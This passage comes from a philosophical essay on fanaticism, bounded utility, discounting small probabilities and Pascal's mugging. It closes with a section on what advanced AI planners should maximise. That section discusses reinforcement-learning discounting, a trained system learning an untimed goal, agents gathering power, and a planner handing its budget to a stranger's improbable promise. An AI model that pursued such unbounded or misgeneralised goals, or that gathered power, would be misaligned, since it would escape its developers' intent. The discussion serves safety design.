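which always lies between −1 and 1. One unit of x might stand for ten billion lives. A sure gain of 1 is worth 0.5, while a 40% chance of 9 is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the sure gain is better. But if we divide all the gains by 100, the ranking reverses. A sure 0.01 is worth 0.0099, and a 40% chance of 0.09 is worth 0.033.

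Wilkinson objects to this reversal because he thinks multiplying every value in two gambles by the same positive number shouldn't change which is better, a principle he calls Scale Independence. If ten lives are worth ten times as much as one, the scaled-up gambles have the same structure as the originals. A defender of caps can reply that people may reasonably care whether the world is good enough, and then absolute amounts matter. But this reply requires a scale with a meaningful zero and unit. Wilkinson points out that the total view usually compares only differences in value, so the defender needs a richer theory of value as well as a cap.

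### The value of ancient Egypt

In 1981, Jefferson McMahan raised what became known as the Egyptology objection to views such as average utilitarianism. If adding a person is good only when it raises the average, then whether you should have a child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson shows that caps on value lead to the same problem even for people who judge outcomes by their totals, because a world's total includes people who died long ago.

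Suppose the choice is again between a sure gain of 1 and a 40% chance of 9, but the past, which neither option affects, contains 99 units of value.

| Value of the past | Sure gain of 1 | 40% chance of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50000 | 0.36000 |
| 99 | 0.99010 | 0.99033 |

With the better past, the gamble ranks higher. The possible totals are now 99, 100 and 108, and the curve is nearly straight between them, so the ranking follows expected value. The gamble's expected gain is 3.6, compared with 1 for the alternative.

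A bad past can make the agent seek risk. If the past is worth −5, a sure gain of 1 brings the total to −4, which is worth −0.8. A 5% chance of gaining 5 is worth 0.95 × (−5/6), or about −0.79. The agent therefore prefers the gamble, although its expected gain is only a quarter of the sure one. Because the choice depends on how bad the past was, someone deciding how to spend money on hospitals would first need to find out how much people suffered in ancient Egypt.

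These choices violate what Wilkinson calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known value to every outcome of two gambles shouldn't change their ranking. The exponential function without a floor satisfies it, as Russell's function did. But the only continuous increasing utility functions that satisfy it are linear or exponential, and none of them has both a ceiling and a floor. Anyone who maximises expected utility therefore has to choose between the Egyptology objection and some form of fanaticism.

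The dependence can also lead people to focus on very unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe an equally happy past but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are false. Someone with a cap might choose the second policy because, if the records are true, value is already near the cap and further benefits hardly matter.

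You could avoid all this by capping only the difference your choice makes and ignoring the rest of the world. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) responds that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not how much of a difference we make. Another reply is that the state of the rest of the world should sometimes matter. In Tarsney's example of the two spacecraft, it seemed reasonable to care whether civilisation would survive elsewhere. That may justify some sensitivity to distant events, but it is hard to see how it could justify taking bigger risks with hospital funding because people in ancient Egypt were miserable.

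### Digging in the Indus Valley

Wilkinson argues that uncertainty about the past can change the rankings of someone who rejects fanaticism but accepts Background Independence, even though no known fact about the past would change them.

Suppose a cautious person can choose between a sure gain of 1 and a 20% chance of gaining 7. If they know what the past was worth, they prefer the sure gain, whatever that value is. Now suppose they don't know what the past was worth. They think there is a 10% chance that it was worth 0, a 9% chance that it was worth −1, an 8.1% chance that it was worth −2, and so on, with each value 90% as likely as the one before. The gamble's result is independent of the past.

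| Chance that the total is at least | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 0 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.271 | 0.344 |
| Gamble | 0.094 | 0.104 | 0.194 | 0.275 | 0.347 |

The gamble is more likely to reach each of these levels and every lower level, so it is better by stochastic dominance. The construction works for any probability above zero if the prize is large enough and the uncertainty is wide enough.

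Wilkinson's Indology objection adds that research could resolve the uncertainty. Suppose you are unsure how much value the Indus Valley Civilisation (about 3300 to 1300 BCE) contained, and years of digging would reveal the exact amount. You already know that you would prefer the sure gain whatever you found, yet you have to prefer the gamble until you do the research. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

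The objection doesn't apply to everyone who rejects fanaticism. If you maximise a utility function with a ceiling and a floor, your expected utility now is an average of what it would be given each possible past. So if the sure gain were better given every possible past, it would also be better now. People who maximise such a function avoid the objection because they violate Background Independence, so they face the Egyptology objection instead. The exponential cap satisfies Background Independence, but it has no floor, which again causes a problem. In this example, anyone whose K is low enough for them to reject the gamble must give both options an expected utility of minus infinity.

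The objection is more serious for people who ignore small probabilities. They could reply that it works only if there is no limit to how bad the past might have been. If there were a worst possible past, the sure gain would guarantee a total at least 1 above it, while the gamble could leave you with that worst total, so the gamble would not be better at every level. A Bronze Age civilisation had finitely many people, so a limit seems reasonable. Wilkinson grants that we may know enough about ancient Egypt to avoid the troublesome distributions. But he suggests that we should give some credence to models with the troublesome shape, and that averaging over many models can preserve that shape.

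Even then, fanatics have the same problem. Lin knew that she would prefer ticket A whatever ticket B had won, but she didn't prefer it beforehand, and Russell proves the general point. The Indology objection therefore gives little reason to prefer fanaticism to its rivals, which fits Barrett's defence of moderate theories. The Egyptology objection is stronger, because it needs only a few possible outcomes and a past whose value everybody knows.

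### Dropping small probabilities

The other standard response is to leave value uncapped and ignore remote chances. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas discuss two recent defenders, Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton. Monton named the approach Nicolausian discounting. In the simplest version, you pick a threshold, such as one in a million, drop every outcome whose probability is lower, however valuable the outcome, and calculate expected value from the rest.

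Not every version of ignoring small probabilities avoids fanaticism. Wilkinson notes that Smith prefers one in which the threshold for a gamble with finitely many outcomes is lower than the probability of its least likely outcome. This version helps with the St Petersburg game, but it doesn't ignore a tiny chance of a vast finite prize.

The simple version depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. Tossing a fair coin 20 times can produce 1,048,576 sequences, each with a probability of less than one in a million. Suppose a rescue saves a slightly different number of people after each sequence, but always at least a million. With a threshold of one in a million, you would have to ignore every outcome. You could group them all into one outcome, "at least a million people saved", but then the verdict depends on how you describe the outcomes. A relative threshold, which drops outcomes much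 less likely than the most likely one, would keep all the sequences. But dividing a likely outcome into many parts can still change which outcomes count.

The simple rule also violates dominance. If two options are identical except that one has an additional one-in-two-million chance of saving a life, the rule ranks them equally. Monton would use dominance to break such ties. But suppose the rival to the coin-toss rescue saves nobody unless there are 20 tails, in which case it saves one more person than the rescue does. The rescue is obviously better, but it doesn't quite dominate its rival, so the tie-breaker doesn't apply.

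Small risks also add up. Suppose a company makes two million decisions, each with an independent one-in-two-million risk of killing someone. If it ignores each risk for being so small, there is still about a 63% chance that at least one person dies. The company could evaluate all the decisions together, but then whether a risk counts depends on how many other decisions the company groups with it.

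Beckstead and Thomas describe a view they call tail discounting, which avoids the simplest problems with ignoring small probabilities. You arrange a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and set aside a small share of the probability at each end, say one in 100,000. You then rank gambles by the expected value of the middle and use the ends only to break ties. Dividing an outcome into slightly different versions makes little difference, because those versions stay next to each other in the order. The tie-breaker also preserves dominance.

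The threshold still has strange effects. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is a trillionth of a percent below it, that gamble is no better than one with a chance slightly above it of creating a single life. But for any sure good, a 0.000011 chance of some finite prize is better, because that chance is just above the threshold. Wilkinson presents this sensitivity as the alternative to violating Scale Independence. A cap makes rankings depend on the size of the stakes, whereas rankings under a threshold depend enormously on tiny differences in probability that people can rarely estimate.

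People who use cut-offs can also lose money for nothing. Tarsney credits Petra Kosonen with arguments of this kind against tail discounting. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and you own a ticket with a 1.5% chance of taking you to a second round, where you have a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Your overall chance of winning is 0.75%, so you ignore it and pay a cent to replace the second-round gamble with a sure $10 if you get there. If you do reach the second round, a 50% chance of $1,000 now looks far better than $10, so you pay another cent to switch back. You then have the original gamble again and have lost two cents. If you don't reach the second round, you have still lost the first cent.

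Someone who foresees the second switch can refuse the first. But they would still pay to bind themselves to the $10, even though they know they would regret it once they reached the second round.

### Small changes to ordinary probabilities

Both approaches have a further limitation, which is easy to miss because most examples of fanaticism compare a sure thing with a remote chance. Tarsney points out that real choices are rarely like this. Your vote, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning.

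He gives an example in which no outcome is improbable. With numbers filled in, the first option offers a 49.9999% chance of 1,000,001 and otherwise 1. The second offers a 50.0001% chance of 1,000,000 and otherwise 0. The choice is in effect between a sure gain of 1 and a two-in-a-million increase in the chance of the large prize. Expected value favours the second option, and so does tail discounting, because the change in probability is in the middle of the distribution. Anyone who finds it fanatical to give up a sure benefit for a two-in-a-million chance will probably object here too.

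A cap can make fanaticism worse by favouring a long shot over a safer option with higher expected value. Suppose the future will contain a trillion good lives, except for a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster that leaves none. You can either add 1,000 lives whatever happens or reduce the probability of disaster by 2 × 10⁻¹³, which adds only 0.2 expected lives. With the exponential cap and K at 10¹⁰, a trillion lives is so close to the cap that the extra 1,000 add almost no utility unless the disaster happens. Adding them raises expected utility by about 10⁻¹³, and reducing the risk raises it by about twice as much.

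Tarsney proves that a theory ranks options in a circle if it always favours a large enough sure improvement over a small enough change in probability. The proof assumes that any outcome can be improved and that a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one. Four equally likely states are enough to show the pattern.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
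| Option B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Option C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Option D | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each option is one step better than the previous one in three states and three steps worse in the fourth. With a million states, each change would look like a sure improvement, with gains in 999,999 of them and a huge loss in one. Someone who always favors the more probable improvement must prefer B to A, C to B, D to C, and A to D, even though all four options offer the same chances of the same values.

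Tarsney also cites Cibinel's argument that ignoring small probabilities can avoid fanaticism only by allowing such cycles. The cycles can be extremely long if the threshold is low, which makes them hard to exploit. But someone who wants to satisfy every intuition against fanaticism still has to accept them.

### Why rival theories often agree

Wilkinson appeals to uncertainty about the rest of the world to object to moderate theories, and Tarsney uses the same uncertainty to argue that the choice between theories often matters less than it seems. If you judge options by total value and are sufficiently uncertain about the parts of the world you can't affect, the option with the higher expected value can stochastically dominate the other. Tail discounting and caps with both a ceiling and a floor satisfy stochastic dominance, so their defenders must then make the same choice as someone who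 maximises expected value.

The required uncertainty depends on the sure gain and on the chance of the prize. As a rough rule, a long shot with a large enough prize dominates when

chance of the prize > sure gain ÷ spread of the background

Here the spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the value you can't affect. In the earlier example, the spread was about 11, and any chance above 10% would have sufficed if the prize were large enough.

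The real spread may be enormous because nobody knows exactly how many people have lived or how good their lives were. Tarsney thinks this uncertainty alone amounts to billions of lives. With a spread of a billion, a gamble whose chance of success is slightly above one in a billion can be better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson reports a similar figure from Tarsney's earlier work, which relied on uncertainty about how many planets have life.

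Tarsney applies the rule to charity. Suppose $3,500 saves one life through a public health programme. On one optimistic estimate, $100 billion would reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, so $3,500 would reduce it by 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If survival has a 1% chance of leading to an astronomically good future, donating $3,500 to reduce extinction risk has a 3.5 × 10⁻¹² chance of bringing about that future. This donation dominates saving the life only if the spread exceeds about 3 × 10¹¹ lives. On a more conservative estimate, the chance is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the spread would have to exceed 7 × 10¹⁴ lives.

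Uncertainty about past humans doesn't reach either level if it amounts to only billions of lives. Tarsney adds the much greater uncertainty about the welfare of past animals and concludes that reducing extinction risk probably dominates. That conclusion depends heavily on how much animals count. It also requires the background to have thick enough tails, since a known worst case would prevent strict dominance. Finally, it assumes that we should care impartially about the total, so the argument doesn't affect someone who caps only the difference they make.

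The agreement also has a limit, because for any fixed background, stochastic dominance stops favouring long shots once their chances are small enough, however large the prize. For example, there is a tiny chance that you are carrying a new pathogen that will wipe out humanity if you go to a restaurant tonight. Maximising expected value might require you to stay at home or wear full protective equipment to work for the rest of your life. Tarsney thinks the chance is too small, relative to the burden of these precautions, for stochastic dominance to require them, so people who reject fanaticism can decline to take them.

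### Allowing a range of attitudes

Permissivism is the view that rationality requires neither fanatical preferences nor the opposite. It may be right in cases where stochastic dominance doesn't rank the options. Tarsney defends a constrained version. He rejects full fanaticism because it exposes people to losses like Lin's, and he rejects the most general opposition to fanaticism because it leads to cycles. Between these extremes, he allows any bounded utility function that rises with value.

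Two people can therefore both be rational if one has a cap with K at 10¹⁰ and the other at 10²⁰, provided both caps have a floor. Offered a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁸ lives in place of a sure 10⁸, the first will refuse and the second will accept. We then don't need to find the one correct K, though each person still faces the Egyptology objection.

Tarsney also allows people to have no settled preference between some safe options and some long shots. The usual worry is that such gaps can lead people to a bad result. Suppose you have no preference between saving 1,000 lives for certain and some long shot, or between the long shot and saving 999. You could turn down the 1,000 lives to keep the long shot available, then choose the 999. Tarsney's solution is to treat preferences as intentions about future choices. If you turn down the 1,000, you must already intend not to settle for 999.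 You can start with no settled preference, but your first choice limits what you can rationally do next.

This gives would-be fanatics a lot of freedom. They can maximise expected value in every choice until they face something like the St Petersburg game, without deciding in advance where they will stop, because ranking a finite list of options exactly by expected value is never irrational. Opponents of fanaticism have somewhat less freedom, because a rule that always prefers sure improvements to tiny changes in probability goes wrong on some finite lists, such as the circle of options above.

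Many people think it is plainly irrational to exchange a guaranteed utopia for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something better. A drawback of Tarsney's view is that it permits us to refuse the exchange but doesn't require everyone to refuse. He acknowledges the worry that this leaves people with too little guidance. His argument from background uncertainty provides some guidance, but only for people who add up value impartially and only when the chances aren't too small.

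## Whether measure-weighted value escapes fanaticism

Tarsney's view often lets people accept or refuse a long shot as they please. Measure-weighted value is stricter, because the weights determine how probable a prize has to be before it is worth a given sacrifice. If the value at each place lies between −1 and 1, the value of a world, V, also lies between −1 and 1, so no change can raise V by more than 2. A gamble that changes the world with probability p, and otherwise leaves it as it is, can raise the expected value of V by at most 2p.

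If you could raise V by 0.1 for certain, you should therefore refuse every gamble with less than a 5% chance of success, whatever the prize. Fanaticism is false on this view, and so is negative fanaticism, because losses have the same limit.

### Very large stakes remain

Hardly any real choice could raise V by 0.1. Suppose your choice affects places that hold a 10⁻³⁰ share of the total weight, and improves them by 0.1. It raises V by 10⁻³¹. A promise to turn the worst possible world into the best is worth 2p, so you should prefer it whenever p is above 5 × 10⁻³². More generally, a chance p of improving places with combined weight b by an amount D is better than improving places with combined weight a by d for certain if

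p > (a × d) / (b × D)

The bound rules out arbitrarily large stakes, but the best prize here is still 2 × 10³¹ times as good as the ordinary choice. The earlier exponential cap, with K at ten billion, was much more protective, because someone who used it preferred one sure life to any prize with a chance below one in ten billion. Spreading the weights more fairly can make matters worse, because if N places share the weight equally, each has only 1/N of it, and improving one place matters less as N grows.

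Unequal weights can also favor a tiny chance of benefiting one person over a certain benefit of the same size to another. With the halving weights, a one-in-a-billion chance of raising the resident of house 1 by 1 is worth 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is about 550 times the value of raising the resident of house 40 by 1 for certain, which is about 9 × 10⁻¹³.

In other cases the bound makes people timid. Suppose the first ten houses are at +1 and the rest of the street is empty, so V is 1,023/1,024. A gamble would fill all the remaining houses at +1, but has a one-in-1,000 risk of emptying the first ten. Its expected value is about 0.999, below the current 0.99902, so maximizing expected value means refusing to create infinitely many happy lives.

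Matolcsi endorses a more moderate refusal in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. He would rather have life on Earth survive without ever expanding than take a one-in-a-million chance of humanity conquering the universe. His theory supports this preference because he gives some additional weight to life on Earth; the bound alone would not justify it. If that weight were less than about a millionth of what humanity could gain by expanding, the theory would imply that he should gamble.

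### The mugger's offer

Matolcsi also uses the bound against Pascal's mugger, who offers to create 3↑↑↑3 happy people (a tower of more than seven trillion 3s) in exchange for five dollars that Matolcsi could spend on an ice cream. He guesses that his situation, together with those of similar beings making the same decision, holds a fraction of the total weight that is not entirely negligible. If so, nothing could be 3↑↑↑3 times as good as the small improvement the ice cream makes to that fraction, and the mugger can't deliver what he promises.

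This works against 3↑↑↑3, but Matolcsi doesn't say what happens with smaller promises. Suppose the ice cream improves situations with a combined weight of 10⁻⁵ by 0.1. A mugger's offer to turn the worst world into the best then beats the ice cream only if the chance that he delivers is above 5 × 10⁻⁷. If only your own situation counts, and its weight is 10⁻³⁰, the threshold falls to 5 × 10⁻³². The defence is therefore much stronger if your decision is linked to many others. But Matolcsi thinks that people new to this kind of reasoning often overestimate how many others on Earth their decisions are linked to.

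Another reply is that you are very unlikely to be in a position to decide the fate of so many people. Yudkowsky's *Pascal’s Muggle* credits this idea to Robin Hanson and calls it a leverage penalty. It rests on a counting argument. Suppose there are N people, and at most 100 people can count as deciding any one person's fate. Then there are at most 100N pairs of a decider and a person whose fate they decide. Someone who decides the fate of X people belongs to X of those pairs, so there can be at most 100N/X such deciders, and a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/X chance of being one. Multiplying this by the X lives at stake gives at most 100 expected lives, however large X is, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his promise.

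The penalty can be severe without making a claim unbelievable. Yudkowsky supposes that the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for a future containing 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. The penalty makes the prior probability of being in that position about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky estimates that our eyes send the brain about a million bits every second.

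Nobody could ever see enough evidence to believe the mugger's claim about a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). Even if he tore open the sky, you would still have to be certain that he was lying about the lives. Yudkowsky also imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. If the equations imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, her colleague has to reject the equations because they would give people on Earth too much influence.

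Even so, you might pay the mugger. Suppose his story gets an additional one-in-10¹² penalty for complexity, and the torn sky is 10¹² times as likely if the story is true. The evidence cancels the complexity penalty but leaves the leverage penalty, so the importance of the offer depends on the strength of the evidence and no longer on the number of lives. The offer is now worth up to 100 expected lives, even though you are still practically certain that the story is false. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind odd and unsatisfactory, but can't see a better prior than one that penalises both complexity and leverage.

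The penalty therefore changes which long shots people accept but does not reduce fanaticism. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, favours extreme confidence that muggers are lying or mistaken, but concedes that assigning low probabilities to large stakes does not entirely remove recklessness.

Measure-weighted value instead makes a similar adjustment to the beneficiaries' weight. If a world has a fixed share of the total weight, the X people in it divide that share, so their combined importance doesn't grow with X. The physicist can then believe her equations, because even a googolplex of descendants can't add more than twice their world's share to V.

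UDASSA also treats the weights as probabilities of being each observer, which gives it a closer counterpart to Hanson's penalty. Picking out one typical person among X takes about log₂ X bits, so that person's weight is about 1/X of their world's weight. This approach works even with infinitely many people, who can't all have equal chances as the counting argument requires.

But the penalty falls on positions that are hard to describe, and a person who controls everybody else may be easy to describe. If a program can find "the person whose decision affects the most others" in 50 bits, that person has at least 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, of their world's weight, however many people they affect. So if you combined UDASSA's probabilities with an unweighted sum of lives, the mugger could once again make his offer more valuable by raising X. If you also weight the lives by UDASSA, the bound on V still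 applies.

### Why the Egyptians drop out

A cap on the total made choices about hospitals depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Fixed weights avoid this. Suppose options A and B lead to values u_A(i) and u_B(i) at each place i. The difference between them is

V(A) − V(B) = Σ μ(i) × (u_A(i) − u_B(i))

If neither option affects place i, then u_A(i) equals u_B(i), so that place adds zero to the difference. For gambles, we can replace each value with its expected value, and the unaffected places still cancel, even if we don't know what happened there or if the same coin toss decided events there and here.

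For example, let houses 1 and 2 represent the past, with a combined weight of ¾ under the halving weights. Every house starts at 0. You can either raise house 3, which has a weight of ⅛, to 0.4 for certain, or take a 40% chance of raising it to 0.9.

| Value at houses 1 and 2 | V with the sure gain | Expected V with the gamble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.700 | −0.705 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
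| +1 | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.005 |

The sure gain is always better by the same amount, so learning about the past can't change the choice. Wilkinson's Scale Independence also holds, as long as the scaled-up values stay between −1 and 1.

Weights normalised over the people who exist lose this advantage, even when a choice doesn't affect who exists. Suppose two people are alive now, and the past contained either nobody else or 998 others, with equal probability. One policy gives a living person a benefit of 0.1 if the past was empty. The other gives the same person a benefit of 0.5 if the past was crowded. With equal weights for everyone who ever exists, the first policy has an expected gain of ½ × 0.1/2, or 0.025, and the second has ½ × 0.5/1,000, or 0.00025. The second policy gives the living person five times the expected benefit, but the first counts as 100 times better, only because a crowded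 past leaves less weight for the living.

### What each view gives up

Impartiality, separability and a bound on the value of a world are now in competition.

| View | Impartial | Separable | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded sum | Yes | Yes, for gambles with finitely many outcomes | No |
| Total with a ceiling and a floor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixed weights that add up to one | No | Yes | Yes |

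There is a short proof that no view has all three if people maximise expected utility. Let n be the number of good lives minus the number of equally bad ones. If only n matters, utility is some function u(n). By separability, adding one known good life far away never changes how gambles rank. A person's rankings of gambles fix their utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, so u(n + 1) = r × u(n) + c for some constants r > 0 and c.

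It follows that each additional life changes utility by r times as much as the previous one. If r is 1, every life adds the same amount, so utility is unbounded in both directions. If r is above 1, the steps grow as we add good lives, so utility has no upper bound. If r is below 1, the steps grow as we add bad lives, so utility has no lower bound. Fixed weights avoid this conclusion because u then depends on where the lives are as well as on n.

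This loss of impartiality affects trade-offs between places as well as comparisons between people. Under the halving weights, V falls by 1 if house 1 falls from +1 to −1. If all the other houses start at 0, raising them all to +1 adds only ½, so no improvement elsewhere can make up for the loss. This violates a principle that Russell calls Compensation.

Russell's model with separate bounded utilities for near and distant events involves the same trade-off with only two places. He also claims that stochastic dominance and full separability, together with a few other assumptions, imply that fanaticism is false, but doesn't include the proof. If he is right, anyone who wants separability for every gamble has to give up both fanaticism and Compensation.

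This may not trouble someone who already cares more about some places than others, since the weights can express that preference. But anyone who thinks suffering matters equally everywhere has to treat the weights as a mistake, even if they lead only to moderate choices.

### How fanaticism can return

The bound on V depends on a limit to how good any one place can be. Without that limit, fanaticism returns, because a small weight only raises the value needed to offset a small probability. For example, a moment worth 10⁶⁰ with a weight of 10⁻³⁰ and a probability of 10⁻²⁰ still contributes 10¹⁰ to the expected value.

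Uncertainty about the weights is less dangerous. Averaging several measures, weighted by your confidence in each, gives another measure, as it did with OSAC's distributions, so the bound still holds. Averaging can also give distant places more weight. If you are 99% confident in the halving weights and 1% confident in the weights 1/(n(n + 1)), house 40 gets a weight of about 6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 9 × 10⁻¹³ under the halving weights alone.

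The problem arises when at least one rival theory uses a scale that isn't limited in this way. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines a theory that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord developed for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an act, according to a given moral theory. Under their approach, you multiply the choiceworthiness each moral theory assigns to an act by your confidence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. In one of Baker's examples, you are 99.999% confident in a moderate theory and 0.001% confident in a fanatical one.

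| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Second act | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

You should therefore choose the second act, even though you are almost certain the first is better. The moderate theory could be measure-weighted value and the fanatical one the unbounded sum. A bound in one theory doesn't prevent fanaticism for people who have any confidence in an unbounded theory. Baker thinks we can't simply exclude unbounded theories, because total utilitarianism is a serious candidate.

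We could instead cap the scores before averaging them. Baker tries the function 100 × tanh(x/100), which lies between −100 and 100. The first act now has an expected utility of about 9.97 and the second about 5, so you follow the moderate theory. But suppose you are 49% confident in a theory that gives one act 100,000 and another 0, and 51% confident in a theory that gives them 0 and 10,000. Both large scores become about 100, so you follow the second theory, although ten times as much is at stake under the first.

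Someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to cap the scores. If they compare the capped and uncapped methods by the size of the stakes, the uncapped method can outweigh the capped one, just as the fanatical theory outweighed the moderate one. Baker suggests that people could avoid this by holding that everyone should follow the correct decision theory, even when unsure which one it is, but does not develop the idea.

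Baker also considers ignoring theories that we know to be false. But any theory has amplified versions, which make the same recommendations for the same reasons but multiply all the stakes by some number, and it is hard to see how we could know that every such version is false. The same problem arises for measures. Multiplying all the weights by 10⁴⁰ doesn't change how they rank worlds, so we can't infer from a measure's rankings that its weights should add up to one. Yet if you give a one-in-10²⁰ chance to a rival measure whose weights add up to 10⁴⁰, the rival will determine almost all your choices.

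Statistical normalisation removes this advantage by rescaling each theory's scores for the available options so that every theory's scores have the same spread. Two theories in which you have equal confidence then have equal influence. Baker objects that the method therefore ignores how much is at stake. His example is someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding case for helping the global poor and Dudeism, a religion based on *The Big Lebowski* that tells people to take it easy. The method would give the two equal influence, but Baker thinks that such a person should put far more effort into helping others than into bowling.

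Matolcsi's OSAC lies somewhere in between. Each distribution has a fixed share, but its effect on a particular choice still depends on how much the choice improves that distribution. He estimates that only about 1/10,000 of his influence on what he cares about comes from acting as if an existing religion were true. Because the shares are fixed, a promise of infinite rewards can't increase that fraction.

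However, the limit on each share doesn't by itself make the influence small. If a single prayer could take a distribution with 1/20,000 of the weight from its worst state to its best, the prayer would be worth 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻³¹ for the ordinary choice above. Matolcsi gets his low figure by applying other discounts. He divides by 100 because it would be strange for God to make the world look materialistic and still send prophets, by 5 because he thinks his actions matter less if a religion is true, and by 3 because the religions he knows omit much of what he values.

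Baker notes that some rival approaches to moral uncertainty avoid fanaticism without a shared scale. You could follow the theory you have most confidence in, or imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. Baker concludes that these rivals look more plausible than maximising expected choiceworthiness. If so, measure-weighted value can stay bounded under moral uncertainty, but only when combined with a separate theory of how to handle that uncertainty.

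Finally, people might be able to change the weights. If building an obelisk raised a civilisation's share from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵, a party there at value 1 would add about 10⁻¹⁵ to V, assuming that the places that lose weight are at 0 on average. That is 10¹⁶ times what the ordinary choice adds, so any chance above 10⁻¹⁶ of building the obelisk would be worth more than the ordinary choice. V still can't exceed 1, but people would again give up sure benefits for tiny chances.

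Separability also fails. If the weights always add up to one, building the obelisk reduces the weight of other places, so whether to build it depends on how well people in those places are doing. Keeping both the bound and separability therefore requires basing the weights on facts that no choice can alter.

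## Choosing what an advanced AI should maximise

What today's leading AI systems pursue comes from training and written guidance, not from a formula like V that developers give them to maximise. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, describes the usual aim as roughly following instructions within constraints. Companies describe the behaviour they want in documents called model specs, which they can also use in training. Thornley and MacAskill call current training methods blunt instruments and expect the resulting preferences to be messy and vary with context.

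A theory of value can still influence such a system. Developers need a rule for deciding which answers to reward when a model practises choosing between gambles, and the written guidance may recommend a way of weighing a sure benefit against a long shot. The theory would matter most for a future system that plans explicitly, searching through possible actions for the one with the highest score. Only such a planner fits the theorems exactly. For a trained model, the theorems are a guide to what could go wrong if it learned the rewarded rule well and applied it to stakes far larger than any in training.

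### Discounted reward

One part of training does use an explicit sum. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. The standard textbook version multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. If no reward is greater than 1, the total can't exceed

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, the limit is 100. Dividing the total by 100 gives the exponential discounting weights from earlier and doesn't change which policy scores highest. Discounted reward is therefore a measure over time, with steps as the locations.

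The limit rules out fanaticism about reward. A chance p of the best possible future, and nothing otherwise, is worth at most 100p, so a sure reward of 1 now is better than any promise with less than a 1% chance of coming true.

Discounting makes an agent neglect everything beyond the near future. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 4 × 10⁻⁵ as much as one now, and the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight. Losing every reward from step 1,000 onwards lowers the total by at most 0.0043, so an agent would accept that loss for an extra 0.005 now. If a step lasts one second, step 1,000 is less than 17 minutes away. Raising γ to 0.9999 lets a reward at step 1,000 keep 90% of its weight, but it also raises the limit on the total to 10,000, and the agent still neglects rewards about 100,000 steps away to the same degree.

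This short horizon could make an agent safer, since the agent has little reason to gather power that will be useful only after step 1,000. But it also has little reason to avoid a disaster that begins after that step.

The limit also applies to the reward, which may differ from what the trained system pursues. A system might learn a goal with no time limit, such as keeping a company profitable, because pursuing that goal earned high rewards in training. Discounting during training doesn't guarantee that the learned goal will be discounted.

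### Promises and all-or-nothing bets

Suppose an explicit planner has a budget that will save 1,000 lives for certain. A stranger asks for the part of it that would save one life, and promises to save a vast number in return. Later he asks for the whole budget. The planner thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can do what he says.

If the planner maximises the expected number of lives saved, it grants the first request when promised two trillion lives and the second when promised 2 × 10¹⁵. A leverage penalty would make huge promises less believable but would not remove fanaticism. With the simplicity priors in de Blanc's theorem, the planner's expected values don't converge.

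The earlier exponential cap works well here. With K at ten billion, the stranger's promise is too unlikely to outweigh even one life. To justify handing over the whole budget, the promise would need about a one in ten million chance of being kept. The planner therefore refuses both requests, however many lives the stranger promises.

Fixed weights may give almost no protection. If saving one life adds 10⁻³¹ to V, as the ordinary choice did earlier, the planner would give up all 1,000 lives for any chance above 5 × 10⁻²⁹ of turning the worst possible world into the best. A one-in-a-trillion chance is far above that, so the planner would spend the entire budget on it if the promised improvement were large enough.

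A planner that ignores chances below one in a million also refuses, but only while it thinks the stranger's chance of keeping his word is below that threshold. If that chance rises to 1.1 in a million, a promise to save a billion lives is worth 1,100 expected lives, so the planner hands over everything, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

Thornley and MacAskill propose something different: training AIs to be risk-averse about the resources they control, such as money and computing power. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), and their main example is the utility function

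u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. This has the same shape as the exponential cap, applied to the AI's own resources. Under CARA, the AI's current wealth makes no difference to which gambles it accepts. To give up $5, it needs more than a 4.9% chance of winning, even if the prize is the whole universe. To give up $100, it needs a 63% chance, and to give up $1,000 it needs 99.995%.

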